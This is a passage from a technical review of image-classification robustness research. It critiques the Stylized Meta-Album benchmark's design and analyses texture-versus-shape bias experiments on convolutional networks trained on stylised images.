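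A more serious doubt is how the trials paired styles with classes. Mussard and colleagues write that they paired three style pictures with three content classes, which could mean either that each class had its own style picture or that every class appeared in all three styles. If each class had its own style picture in both the training and test images, the classifier could identify the class from the style alone. Fidelity would then be high even if no object were visible, and the classifier would pass the check by using the shortcut that SMA is meant to study. This could not happen if every class appeared in all three styles.

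It also leaves open whether the three classes came from the same dataset, which matters because telling a duck from an aeroplane and a satellite image is much easier than telling three kinds of duck apart. If the 100 trials covered all 25 styles, each style appeared in only about 12 of them, always with two other style pictures, so small differences between styles could easily be due to chance.

Even with a sound design, fidelity would measure only what a network can learn from stylised images, because the classifier trains on them before the test. The Stylized-ImageNet results suggest that this training has a large effect. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 79.0 percent accuracy on them, which is 0.85 times the 92.9 percent that the same architecture reached on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs reached 16.4 percent accuracy on the stylised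 images, a ratio of 0.18. Neither ratio measures how many of the objects a person would recognise.

Researchers have to test people to find out whether stylised images are still recognisable. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, showed images from Stylized-ImageNet to five observers in a dark room. Each observer classified 800 images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. The researchers tested 17 kinds of altered image this way because, they argue, people can't be assumed to recognise such images almost perfectly. For some of the other alterations, such as blur, they excluded levels at which people scored below 20 percent, since comparing a network's errors with human guesses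 would be futile.

In SMA, people judge the stylised images mainly when sorting the style pictures, and Mussard and colleagues report no test of human recognition on the finished datasets. Such a test would be harder to run than the one on Stylized-ImageNet, because most people cannot name 20 breeds of dog even in ordinary photographs. It would need either experts or broader categories, and broader categories would not show whether stylisation had preserved the markings that distinguish the breeds.

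### Selecting for fidelity

Mussard and colleagues use the fidelity scores in two ways that do not fit together well. In their main text, the high scores confirm that the earlier filtering worked. In an appendix, they rank 25 styles by fidelity, keep the top 20 and discard the rest. If they chose the styles for their high scores, the scores cannot also serve as independent evidence that the choice was good. (In another appendix, as described above, they choose the 20 by hand.)

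The selection also makes the benchmark easier, so a classifier's average accuracy is probably higher across SMA's styles than across styles in general. A style can get a low fidelity score either because it destroys the object or because networks struggle to learn from images that people still find clear. Styles of the first kind should be removed, but anyone who studies robustness would want to keep the second kind, and fidelity cannot distinguish them.

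The effect has limits, because the fidelity classifier trains on the style before its test. A style that is hard to classify only when it is new to the network can still get a high score. Some difficult shifts remain in SMA. For example, a network trained on birds in the arts-and-crafts style correctly classified only 40 percent of those in the dawn style.

### Keeping the versions of a photograph together

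Each photograph in SMA has 20 versions with the same pose and background. If a researcher ignores this and assigns half of all the images to the training set at random, the chance that a given test image has none of its 19 other versions in the training set is about one in 500,000. Researchers call this overlap between training and test images data leakage. It could let a network memorise that a certain branch goes with "wood duck" and recognise the branch in the test image without having learned much about wood ducks.

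To prevent leakage between splits, Mussard and colleagues kept all versions of a photograph in the same split when they studied unequal accuracy between groups. They used 50 percent of the data for training, 20 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing. SMA comes without ready-made splits, so every other user has to take the same precaution. The accompanying datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset, is not much help because Mussard and colleagues answered the question about redundancies by saying there are none.

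The mistake is particularly easy to make in a test of domain shift. The cloud and Chinese art styles are applied to the same photographs, so a network trained on one style and tested on the other may be tested on photographs it was trained on, even though no stylised image is in both sets. Mussard and colleagues mention a 50/50 split for their experiments of this kind but not whether they made it by photograph. If they split each style independently, about half of the test photographs would also have been in the training data in another style, and the reported accuracies would probably be too high.

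Stylized-ImageNet largely avoids the problem because each photograph has only one version. Geirhos explains in *Stylized ImageNet*, the online guide to building the dataset, that ImageNet's training and validation photographs also stay in separate folders.

### What the style-transfer program adds

Mussard and colleagues acknowledge that AdaIN can leave artefacts, marks that come from neither the photograph nor the style picture. How much they matter depends on the experiment. If a network is trained and tested on stylised images, all of them have passed through the same decoder. A flaw common to every image cannot help the network identify the class, although it may still make recognition harder. If the network has trained only on photographs, the artefacts are part of the shift and may cause some of the fall in accuracy. SMA includes the original photographs as a baseline, but not α = 0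 copies, which could serve as a control for the decoder.

Lin and colleagues found signs that a style-transfer method can add a style of its own. They compared three methods as sources of extra training images. The images generally improved robustness less when the style picture had to show the same class as the photograph, presumably because the two pictures were then more alike. The restriction made little difference for one of the methods, TPFR. Its makers had trained its decoder to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real paintings, so Lin and colleagues suggest that it may add painting-like features whatever the style picture contains.

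Lin and colleagues point out that how much AdaIN changes a photograph depends on how far the photograph's feature statistics are from those of the style picture. An aeroplane against a grey sky may change little in the cloud style, while a dog on a red carpet may change a lot. AdaIN can therefore alter two groups with the same style label by different amounts. If a classifier does worse on one group, the cause may be the size of the change rather than any association between style and class.

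The choice of style pictures can also bias a whole dataset. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that paintings gave Stylized-ImageNet too much high-frequency detail, which might explain why a network trained on it did worse on blurred images.

A stylised photograph is not equivalent to a painting. Mussard and colleagues illustrate their idea of style with portraits of one person by several artists, but an artist also decides what to keep. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a painter might render a giraffe in careful detail and leave the background vague. AdaIN applies the same statistics across the whole picture, regardless of which parts matter, so it can blur the markings on a bird's wing as easily as the leaves behind it.

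### Few style pictures, and who owns them

SMA's almost 2.86 million images use only 800 style pictures. In the bird dataset, all 4,531 images in the cloud style share 40 pictures of clouds, about 113 images for each. Even if all versions of a photograph are kept in the same split, the same cloud picture can be used to style both training and test images. A network may then learn the palettes of those 40 pictures instead of features common to clouds.

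This may not matter much for a study of spurious correlations, since the network only needs some way to tell the styles apart. It matters more if a researcher wants to draw conclusions about cloudy images in general, because the test should then use cloud pictures that were left out of training. Such a test is possible because Mussard and colleagues have published a version of the AdaIN program that accepts new style pictures.

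Pictures scraped from the web also raise ownership problems. Mussard and colleagues do not distribute the 800 originals because of possible licence restrictions. They release the stylised images for non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence, arguing that these differ enough from the sources to count as "fair and transformative use". That argument is their own assessment, and the project's website offers no warranty that the material is free of infringement.

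They publish the activations that VGG-19 computes from the style pictures, not the pictures themselves, so that others can apply the same styles to new photographs. This helps with reproducibility, but a user could probably recover a recognisable copy of many of the pictures, because AdaIN's decoder is designed to turn such activations back into images.

Geirhos does not distribute the full Stylized-ImageNet. Users download the paintings from Kaggle, obtain ImageNet themselves and run the stylisation program. The resulting dataset takes up about 134 gigabytes of disk space. Users who only need a test set can download a smaller version with 16 classes, which includes human answers for comparison.

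## How are style and label tied together in the training set?

In the complete Stylized Meta-Album, every photograph appears in all 20 styles, so an image's style gives no information about its class. Researchers create a link between the two by leaving images out of the training set. For their study of unequal accuracy between groups, Mussard and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They chose K content classes and K styles, which gives K² groups.
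2. They gave each class a different dominant style and kept all the training images in these K dominant groups.
3. In each of the other K(K − 1) groups, the minority groups, they kept only a fraction μ of the training images.
4. They also cut each class at random to between 30 and 100 percent of its images, because real datasets often have more images of some classes than of others.

They kept the validation and test sets balanced across the groups.

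The wood duck example has K = 3 and μ = 0.1. The 428 ducks in the autumn style are the dominant group, and each of the two minority groups has 10 percent of that number, rounded to 43. The other two birds have different totals because of the random cut.

The ten-to-one proportion is more reliable than the counts. OpenML's *Stylized_Meta_Album_BRD_STY_Extended* (2024), the public record of the bird dataset, lists between 4,260 and 5,460 stylised images per class, or 213 to 273 per style. A training set made from half the photographs could therefore hold at most about 137 wood ducks in the autumn style, and it is unclear where the count of 428 comes from.

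### What a classifier could gain from the style

Suppose a classifier ignores the object and always names the class that goes with the image's style. Mussard and colleagues do not report how often this rule would be right in training, but we can calculate it from their design. A class with n images in its dominant style has μn images in each of the K − 1 other styles, and the rule is right only for the n dominant ones. Its training accuracy, a, is therefore:

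a = n / (n + (K − 1)μn) = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ)

The random cut does not change the result from the equal-class case, because it shrinks a class's dominant and minority groups in the same proportion. Take two classes with 1,000 and 300 images in their dominant styles. At μ = 0.1, they have another 100 and 30 images in each other's style, so the rule is right for 1,300 of the 1,430 images, or 91 percent. The cut does make some styles more predictive of the label than others. Of the images in the larger class's style, 97 percent belong to that class, compared with 75 percent for the smaller class.

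On the balanced test set, every class appears equally often in every style, so the rule is right for one image in K. It scores 100 percent in the dominant groups and zero in all the others, so its worst-group accuracy is zero for any K. A classifier that used only the content and recognised it perfectly would score 100 percent in every group.

Average accuracy is harder to interpret when there are few classes. With two classes, half of the test images have the style paired with their class in training, so a classifier that only follows style still scores 50 percent. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, also tested on only the images whose style conflicts with their class, where such a classifier scores zero regardless of the number of classes.

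The table gives the results of the calculation for μ = 0.1 and classes of equal size.

| K | Groups | Style rule, training | Style rule, balanced test | Drop in percentage points | Normalised mutual information |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 40.9 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 16 | 76.9% | 25.0% | 51.9 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 64 | 58.8% | 12.5% | 46.3 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 144 | 47.6% | 8.3% | 39.3 | 0.22 |

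Raising K from 2 to 12 therefore adds groups and nearly halves the training accuracy that a classifier could get from style alone. For every 100 images in its dominant style, a class has 10 counterexamples when K = 2 but 110 when K = 12. Even raising K from 2 to 4 reduces this accuracy more than doubling μ to 0.2 at K = 2, which would leave it at 83 percent.

Mussard and colleagues varied K only at μ = 0.1, and μ only at K = 2. They attribute the smaller differences between training methods at large K to greater image diversity, but a weaker shortcut could also contribute.

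How much the link weakens depends on the measure. The last column of the table uses normalised mutual information, taken from *Change is Hard* (2023). It measures how much knowing the style reduces uncertainty about the class, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and it falls steadily as K rises.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, instead compare the training distribution p with the test distribution q. For a nuisance factor with separate values, such as style, their measure of correlation shift is:

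D_cor = ½ Σ_z √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

The outer sum covers the styles that occur in both sets. For this design, with equal classes, the formula reduces to a − 1/K, which is the drop in the style rule's accuracy from training to test. This drop grows from K = 2 to K = 4, because the accuracy of guessing falls faster than the style rule's accuracy, and then shrinks. All three measures show the link weakening from K = 4 to K = 12, but not all of them show it weakening from K = 2 to K = 4.

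### Keeping the shortcut equally strong

To study the number of groups separately, a researcher can choose the style-only accuracy a first and then calculate μ for each K:

μ = (1 − a) / (a(K − 1))

With a = 0.75 and K = 4, μ is 0.25 / (0.75 × 3), or 0.11. Keeping a at 0.91, the value Mussard and colleagues had with two classes, requires μ to fall to 0.009 at K = 12. The next table shows how many training images this would leave in an average minority group before the random cut. Half the photographs go into the training set, which gives about 113 per class for the birds and 750 for PLT_NET, one of the plant datasets.

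| K | μ for a = 0.91 | Birds per minority group | Plants per minority group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.100 | 11 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 4 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 2 | 11 |
| 12 | 0.009 | 1 | 7 |

The plant dataset is large enough for this, but the bird dataset barely is, because the random cut could leave some of its minority groups empty. More fundamentally, if *a* is held constant as *K* rises, each class has the same total number of counterexamples spread over more styles. Raising *K* therefore means accepting either smaller minority groups or a weaker shortcut.

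One way to deal with this is to run more combinations of K and μ and compare those with similar values of a. At K = 8 and μ = 0.05, style alone would give 74 percent accuracy in training, close to the 77 percent at K = 4 and μ = 0.1. If results still differed between them, the strength of the shortcut would probably not be the reason, although the minority groups would differ in size.

Nam and colleagues already set the strength of the link directly. They used ten handwritten digits, each mostly in its own colour, and controlled the share of training images that followed this pattern. As they raised the share from 95 to 99.5 percent, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on balanced test images fell from 77.6 to 35.3 percent. So the strength of the link can greatly affect accuracy even when the number of classes stays the same. These links are also much stronger than those in Stylized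 Meta-Album. With ten classes, a share of 99.5 percent corresponds to a μ of about 0.0006.

Jeon and colleagues kept counterexamples at 1 percent in every spurious-correlation test, whether the dataset had two classes or five. They found these tests harder than those with rare or unseen attribute values. But 1 percent is very few, and the ranking might change if the correlation were weaker. Wiles and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation by keeping all the correlated images and adding different numbers of uncorrelated ones.

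Even a weak link between style and label can be harmful. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes a study of skin-cancer images, found that networks learned spurious correlations even from training data with little bias. The 48 percent at K = 12 is still almost six times what guessing would give, so a network could gain a good deal from using the style early in training.

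### Whether a network uses the link

Style-only accuracy measures how well style predicts the label in the data, but it doesn't show whether a network will rely on style. Nam and colleagues tested this with training images in which 99 percent followed a fixed pairing of digit and colour. A network trained to name the digit reached only 50.3 percent accuracy on balanced test images, compared with 96.4 percent after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, reached almost 100 percent. The link between digit and colour was equally strong in both cases, but colour is easier to learn than digit shape. Nam and colleagues concluded that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended target.

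*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* similarly argues that mutual information reflects how often labels and attributes occur together but not how easily a network can learn either. In an extreme case, a network that receives only greyscale images cannot use a link between colour and label, however strong.

The same work proposes a measure that takes the network into account. It compares an ordinarily trained network with one trained with more weight on images from small groups, which discourages the shortcut. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group. A high score means the extra weight helped that group a lot. On Waterbirds, the score rose when the researchers strengthened the link between bird and background. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the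 shortcut less useful without changing how often each background appeared with each bird.

A comparable score for each K in Stylized Meta-Album would be useful, because as K rises the network has to distinguish more species and more styles, which changes the difficulty of both tasks. The formula for a assumes that a classifier always identifies the style correctly, but some styles, such as "cloud" and "hurricane", probably look alike, so the benefit of following style may be smaller than the table's figures.

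### Other ways to assign styles

With μ = 1 and equal classes, style would not predict the label, just as in Stylized-ImageNet, where paintings are assigned to images at random. An experiment on such images cannot test whether a network would rely on style when it does predict the label.

A benchmark can also hold some styles out of training, for example by training on clouds and testing on Chinese art. Ye and colleagues call this diversity shift, and measure it as half the total difference in frequency over the feature values (here, styles) that occur in only the training set or only the test set. For clouds and Chinese art, diversity shift is 1, its maximum, and correlation shift is zero because the sets share no styles. In the design with dominant and minority groups, diversity shift is zero and all of the difference is correlation shift.

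If every training image has the cloud style, that style cannot help a network tell classes apart. Errors on Chinese art then indicate that what the network learned works less well on an unfamiliar appearance, not that it learned a false association between style and class. In the domain-adaptation benchmark of Mussard and colleagues, most methods also receive unlabelled images in the test style, so only the baseline without adaptation measures how well a network classifies images in a style absent from the benchmark's training images.

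| Design | Training accuracy from style alone, with equal classes | Test images | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant style per class | 1/(1 + (K − 1)μ) | Same styles, balanced | Does the classifier rely on a style that predicted the label in training? |
| Random styles | About 1/K | Random styles | Can it recognise objects when the style is uninformative? |
| Held-out styles | 1/K if each class has the same mix of styles | New styles | Can it recognise objects in an unfamiliar style? |

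These questions can have different answers for the same training method. Ye and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Success on held-out styles is therefore weak evidence that a method resists spurious correlations.

The choice of validation set also affects what an experiment tests. Mussard and colleagues selected their training settings on balanced validation images with known groups, so even methods that ignored style during training benefited indirectly from information about it. Jeon and colleagues used validation images with the same correlation as the training set, which is closer to the situation of a developer who does not know the correlation exists.

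With one dominant style per class, the minority groups are also small, so a network may fail on thunderstorm ducks either because it associates that style with another bird or because it trained on only 43 of them. Training on a second set with 43 images in every group would help to separate these explanations. If the network then did better on thunderstorm ducks, despite seeing no more of them and far fewer images overall, the link between style and class must have caused at least some of the original errors. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the loss of so many other images could have cancelled out the benefit of removing the link.

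## What did the first stylised experiments find about texture and shape?

Geirhos and colleagues presented a study of texture bias at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. They asked whether networks trained on ordinary photographs recognise an elephant by its skin or its shape.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, used the texture-synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues to scramble photographs, keeping their local patterns but not their overall layout. People found many of the results hard to recognise, yet the accuracy of VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. Texture was evidently enough for this network most of the time. This did not fit a common view at the time, that networks combine edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes such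 as cars. But the test could not show which cue a network follows when shape is available too.

### Why sketches and silhouettes were not enough

Geirhos and colleagues began by removing texture. They collected 160 colour pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and turned them into black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category, showing animal skin or fur, or many copies of an object side by side.

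People and networks recognised almost all the original pictures, the greyscale copies and the textures. The networks did so partly because the researchers kept only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly. The silhouettes and drawings were harder. In the results listed in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), ten people averaged 75 percent on the silhouettes and 87 percent on the edge drawings, while ResNet-50 scored 54 and 14 percent. Guessing would give about 6 percent.

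This result could mean that the network needs texture, or only that the images were unfamiliar. ResNet-50 had trained on photographs, and a line drawing differs from a photograph in almost every statistic, so the network might have failed even if it normally used shape. Style transfer avoided this problem because its images still have rich colours and textures. The network's answer to a cue-conflict image also shows which cue had more influence.

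### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues used the slow optimisation method to apply the texture pictures to the object pictures. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in all. They left out of the analysis the 80 images in which both categories were the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, because shape and texture did not conflict.

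The procedure for human observers came from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Each observer looked at a small square, then briefly at the image, then at a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues say the image was shown for 300 milliseconds in their main text but 200 in their appendix. The 200 figure is probably correct, because it fits their total of 2.2 seconds per trial.

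The researchers gave observers neutral instructions to click on the category they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

The study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments. Only ten people classified the cue-conflict images under neutral instructions, in 12,800 trials.

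The measure of the result is shape bias, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* writes as:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N_texture is the number that match the texture's. Answers that match neither do not count. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a ResNet-50 of their own. The model gave the shape's category for 11.7 percent of the images and the texture's for 48.4 percent, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 percent. The other 39.9 percent of its answers matched neither cue.

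The table gives the original results. The last column has later figures for versions of three networks in PyTorch, a standard software library. Those figures come from Geirhos and colleagues, as quoted by Hermann and colleagues.

| | Shape bias | Texture share | Shape bias, PyTorch version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human observers | 95.9% | 4.1% | |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% | |
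| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% | 9.2% |

The gap between people and networks is very large. The differences among the networks are less certain, because AlexNet's shape bias was 18 points lower in the second version. Geirhos and colleagues also found a texture bias in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection.

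In *Beyond accuracy*, observers named the shape's category for 78 percent of the images on average. The 95.9 percent is higher because it counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Together, the two figures imply that roughly one answer in five matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

They ran two further experiments with the same images to check the effect of the instructions. Ten observers told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. Another ten, told to ignore shape and name the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. Hermann and colleagues calculated from these data that this second group named the right texture for only 14.2 percent of the images. People had easily recognised the same textures on their own, so the difficulty came from recognising them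 on another object. The human shape bias may therefore partly reflect a failure to identify textures, as well as a choice between two cues that people could identify.

In another control, 32 observers classified silhouettes filled with a texture. People again mostly followed shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, independently ran a similar test on VGG-19 with 40 images, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's for 23 images, made up of 17 of the 20 animals and 6 of the 20 manufactured objects. Its top answer matched either cue for only nine of the 40 images, so these comparisons often involve two small probabilities. Still, the two experiments suggest that the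 strength of the texture bias depends on the objects and on how the experimenter combines the cues.

### Training without useful textures

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the label in photographs, training them on images where it doesn't should change what they learn. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22 to 81 percent. The test images were made with a method other than AdaIN, so adaptation to AdaIN's output can't alone explain the increase.

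Even the network with the strongest shape bias was still far from classifying images as people do. *Beyond accuracy* measures how much more often two observers get the same images right and wrong than their accuracies alone would predict, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across four networks with increasing shape bias, from 20.5 to 81.4 percent, agreement with people on the cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195.

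The next table gives each network's accuracy on photographs and on stylised images, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions. The number after each BagNet's name is its patch width in pixels.

| Network | Trained on photographs, tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on photographs |
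|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

In the top row, ResNet-50 performed poorly on stylised images after training on photographs, but reached 82.6 percent accuracy on photographs after training on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that shape-based features transfer well.

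The comparison is less even than it appears, because the stylised training started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which worked better than starting afresh. The network that scored 82.6 percent had therefore trained on both kinds of image, while the one that scored 16.4 percent had trained only on photographs. The earlier training is unlikely to explain the whole result, since BagNet-9 also started from ImageNet weights and its accuracy on photographs still fell from 70.0 to 10.9 percent after stylised training. But the table has no figure for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images alone.

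Training on stylised images alone also made the network less accurate on photographs. Its top answer was correct 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on both photographs and stylised images avoided most of this loss, and Geirhos and colleagues reported that it also improved robustness and object detection.

### What the BagNet check proves

A BagNet calculates the evidence for every class from each patch separately, then averages over the patches, so rearranging them would not change its prediction. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, it reached 70.0 percent accuracy on photographs, so a classifier can do well on ImageNet without any information about an object's overall shape. This leaves open whether an ordinary ResNet-50 works the same way, since that network could use both local and global information.

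Small patches are not enough to classify stylised images well. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches was 6.5 points behind ResNet-50 on photographs but 30.1 points behind on stylised images. ResNet-50 must have gained its advantage by combining information across larger areas, which supports the claim that Stylized-ImageNet discourages reliance on small patterns.

Small patterns are not always textures, though. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave BagNets the most evidence for "tench", a large fish, they often found fingers against a greenish background. Anglers hold up their catch for the camera, so fingers predict the label and serve as a shortcut, even though they have a shape and are not a texture.

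A network that uses a larger area of the image may still not use the whole outline. When Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of silhouettes but kept the local contours, human accuracy fell to 28 percent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks trained on photographs use local shape but not global shape. They did not test a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, so their experiment doesn't show whether the 81 percent reflects whole outlines or larger pieces of them.

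### Where the preference comes from

The effect of stylised training suggests that the preference for texture depends on the training data. Hermann and colleagues examined this more closely by varying the data, the training task and the architecture.

One group of researchers tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label, and varied the amount of training data from 5 to 100 percent. One of their three datasets consisted of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. It gives the fairest comparison because the shape and the texture are both letters and differ only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter.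 The convolutional design therefore does not force a network to rely on texture.

Random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training, may favour texture. Each time the network processes a photograph, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8 and 100 percent of the image and enlarges it. A small rectangle from a picture of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but no recognisable outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of four networks rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

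They then altered the training images in ways that resemble changes in lighting and focus. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. Accuracy here counts only the top answer.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
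| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

By the last row, the network classified images by shape more often than by texture, though it had not trained on any stylised images. About 38 percent of its answers still matched neither cue, so it had shifted from one cue to the other without recognising more of the images. It also lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues found this trade-off comparable to the one from stylised training, which produced a higher shape bias and a larger drop in accuracy.

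The training task had a smaller effect. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog with similar outlines, so networks trained on its labels might learn to rely on fur. To test this, Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained with class labels to networks that had learned their features without them. One of the latter had learned to detect whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. With ResNet-50, this task raised shape bias from 21.9 to 32.3 percent. But the share of shape answers rose only from 13.5 to 14.2 percent, and most of the increase in shape bias came from a fall in texture answers.

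SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar internal responses to altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0 percent. A network trained with labels on the same kinds of altered images reached 40.4 percent, so the alterations apparently mattered more than the training task.

Changing the architecture did not remove texture bias either. A ResNet-50 with a form of local attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2 percent, against 23.2 percent for the comparison network. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3 percent. Among 16 networks with high ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, but all 16 followed texture more often than shape.

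Hermann and colleagues also tested whether the networks lose information about shape or merely give it little weight. They trained linear classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from a network's internal activations. Using the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, the classifiers identified shape with 66.2 percent accuracy and texture with 80.9 percent. For AlexNet, they identified shape with 77.9 percent accuracy and texture with 65.6 percent. Guessing would give about 6 percent. Both networks therefore held considerable information about shape, even though their final answers mostly followed texture. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers, which suggests that some of this information is lost before the final answer.

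### Why researchers called it a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues suggested in their original study that a network may learn little besides texture if texture is enough to label photographs correctly. In their 2020 work on shortcut learning, they argued more generally that training a classifier reinforces any feature that separates the classes in the data, whether or not it is part of what people mean by a label such as "elephant". Texture separates the classes well on ImageNet, and a network that relies on it fails when the textures change.

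The results of Hermann and colleagues fit this account. Their networks could learn shape and contained information about it, but the small random crops used in ordinary training made texture the more reliable cue. Training on different images changed how much the networks relied on texture.

The poor score on Stylized-ImageNet is better evidence of a shortcut than the cue-conflict result. A lemur painted in any style is still a lemur, so a wrong label is an error. But a cat with elephant skin has no clearly correct label, as the observers were told in their instructions. "Elephant" is a mistake only if we assume that shape defines the object.

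Texture is also an unusual kind of shortcut. A metal token on an X-ray has nothing to do with pneumonia, but elephant skin is a property of elephants and predicts the label almost everywhere outside a laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues accept that texture is an important attribute, but they object to a classifier that defines an object by texture alone. They add that matching human judgement is not always the aim, for example in medicine.

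A network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may also depend on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time and concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found greater reliance on texture when they compared alterations that did similar damage to the images.

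## Do cue-conflict images measure what they are meant to measure?

On cue-conflict images, a standard ResNet-50 follows texture in almost four out of five decisions. Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence of how networks recognise ordinary photographs. This inference assumes that both cues are about equally strong in the image, that neither contains the other, and that the score reflects how well the network recognises each. Researchers have since challenged all three assumptions.

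The debate is easier to follow if we separate three properties that the word "bias" tends to run together:

- **Preference** is which cue a network follows when the two point to different classes.
- **Reliance** is how much accuracy it loses when an experimenter weakens or removes one cue.
- **Ability** is how well it recognises objects when only one cue is available.

A cue-conflict test measures only which cue observers prefer, and they may still be able to recognise the other one. The human observers, for example, could recognise textures on their own but did not prefer them when texture conflicted with shape.

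### Texture fills the background

When style transfer applies the texture of clocks to a photo of an aeroplane, it covers the sky as well as the aeroplane, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) tested whether the amount of each cue matters. The experiments used ten simple features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned classes that each combined two of these features. The test images paired features from different classes, so the network's answer indicated which feature it followed. It more often followed features with more pixels, whatever their type. When Wolff and Wolff made the large features small and the small ones large, the preferences reversed. When pixel counts were matched, the network showed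 no preference among shape, texture and colour.

They then altered the original cue-conflict images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them without retraining it. The first two columns of figures in the table are their results, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication.

| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
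| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White, object reduced to 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
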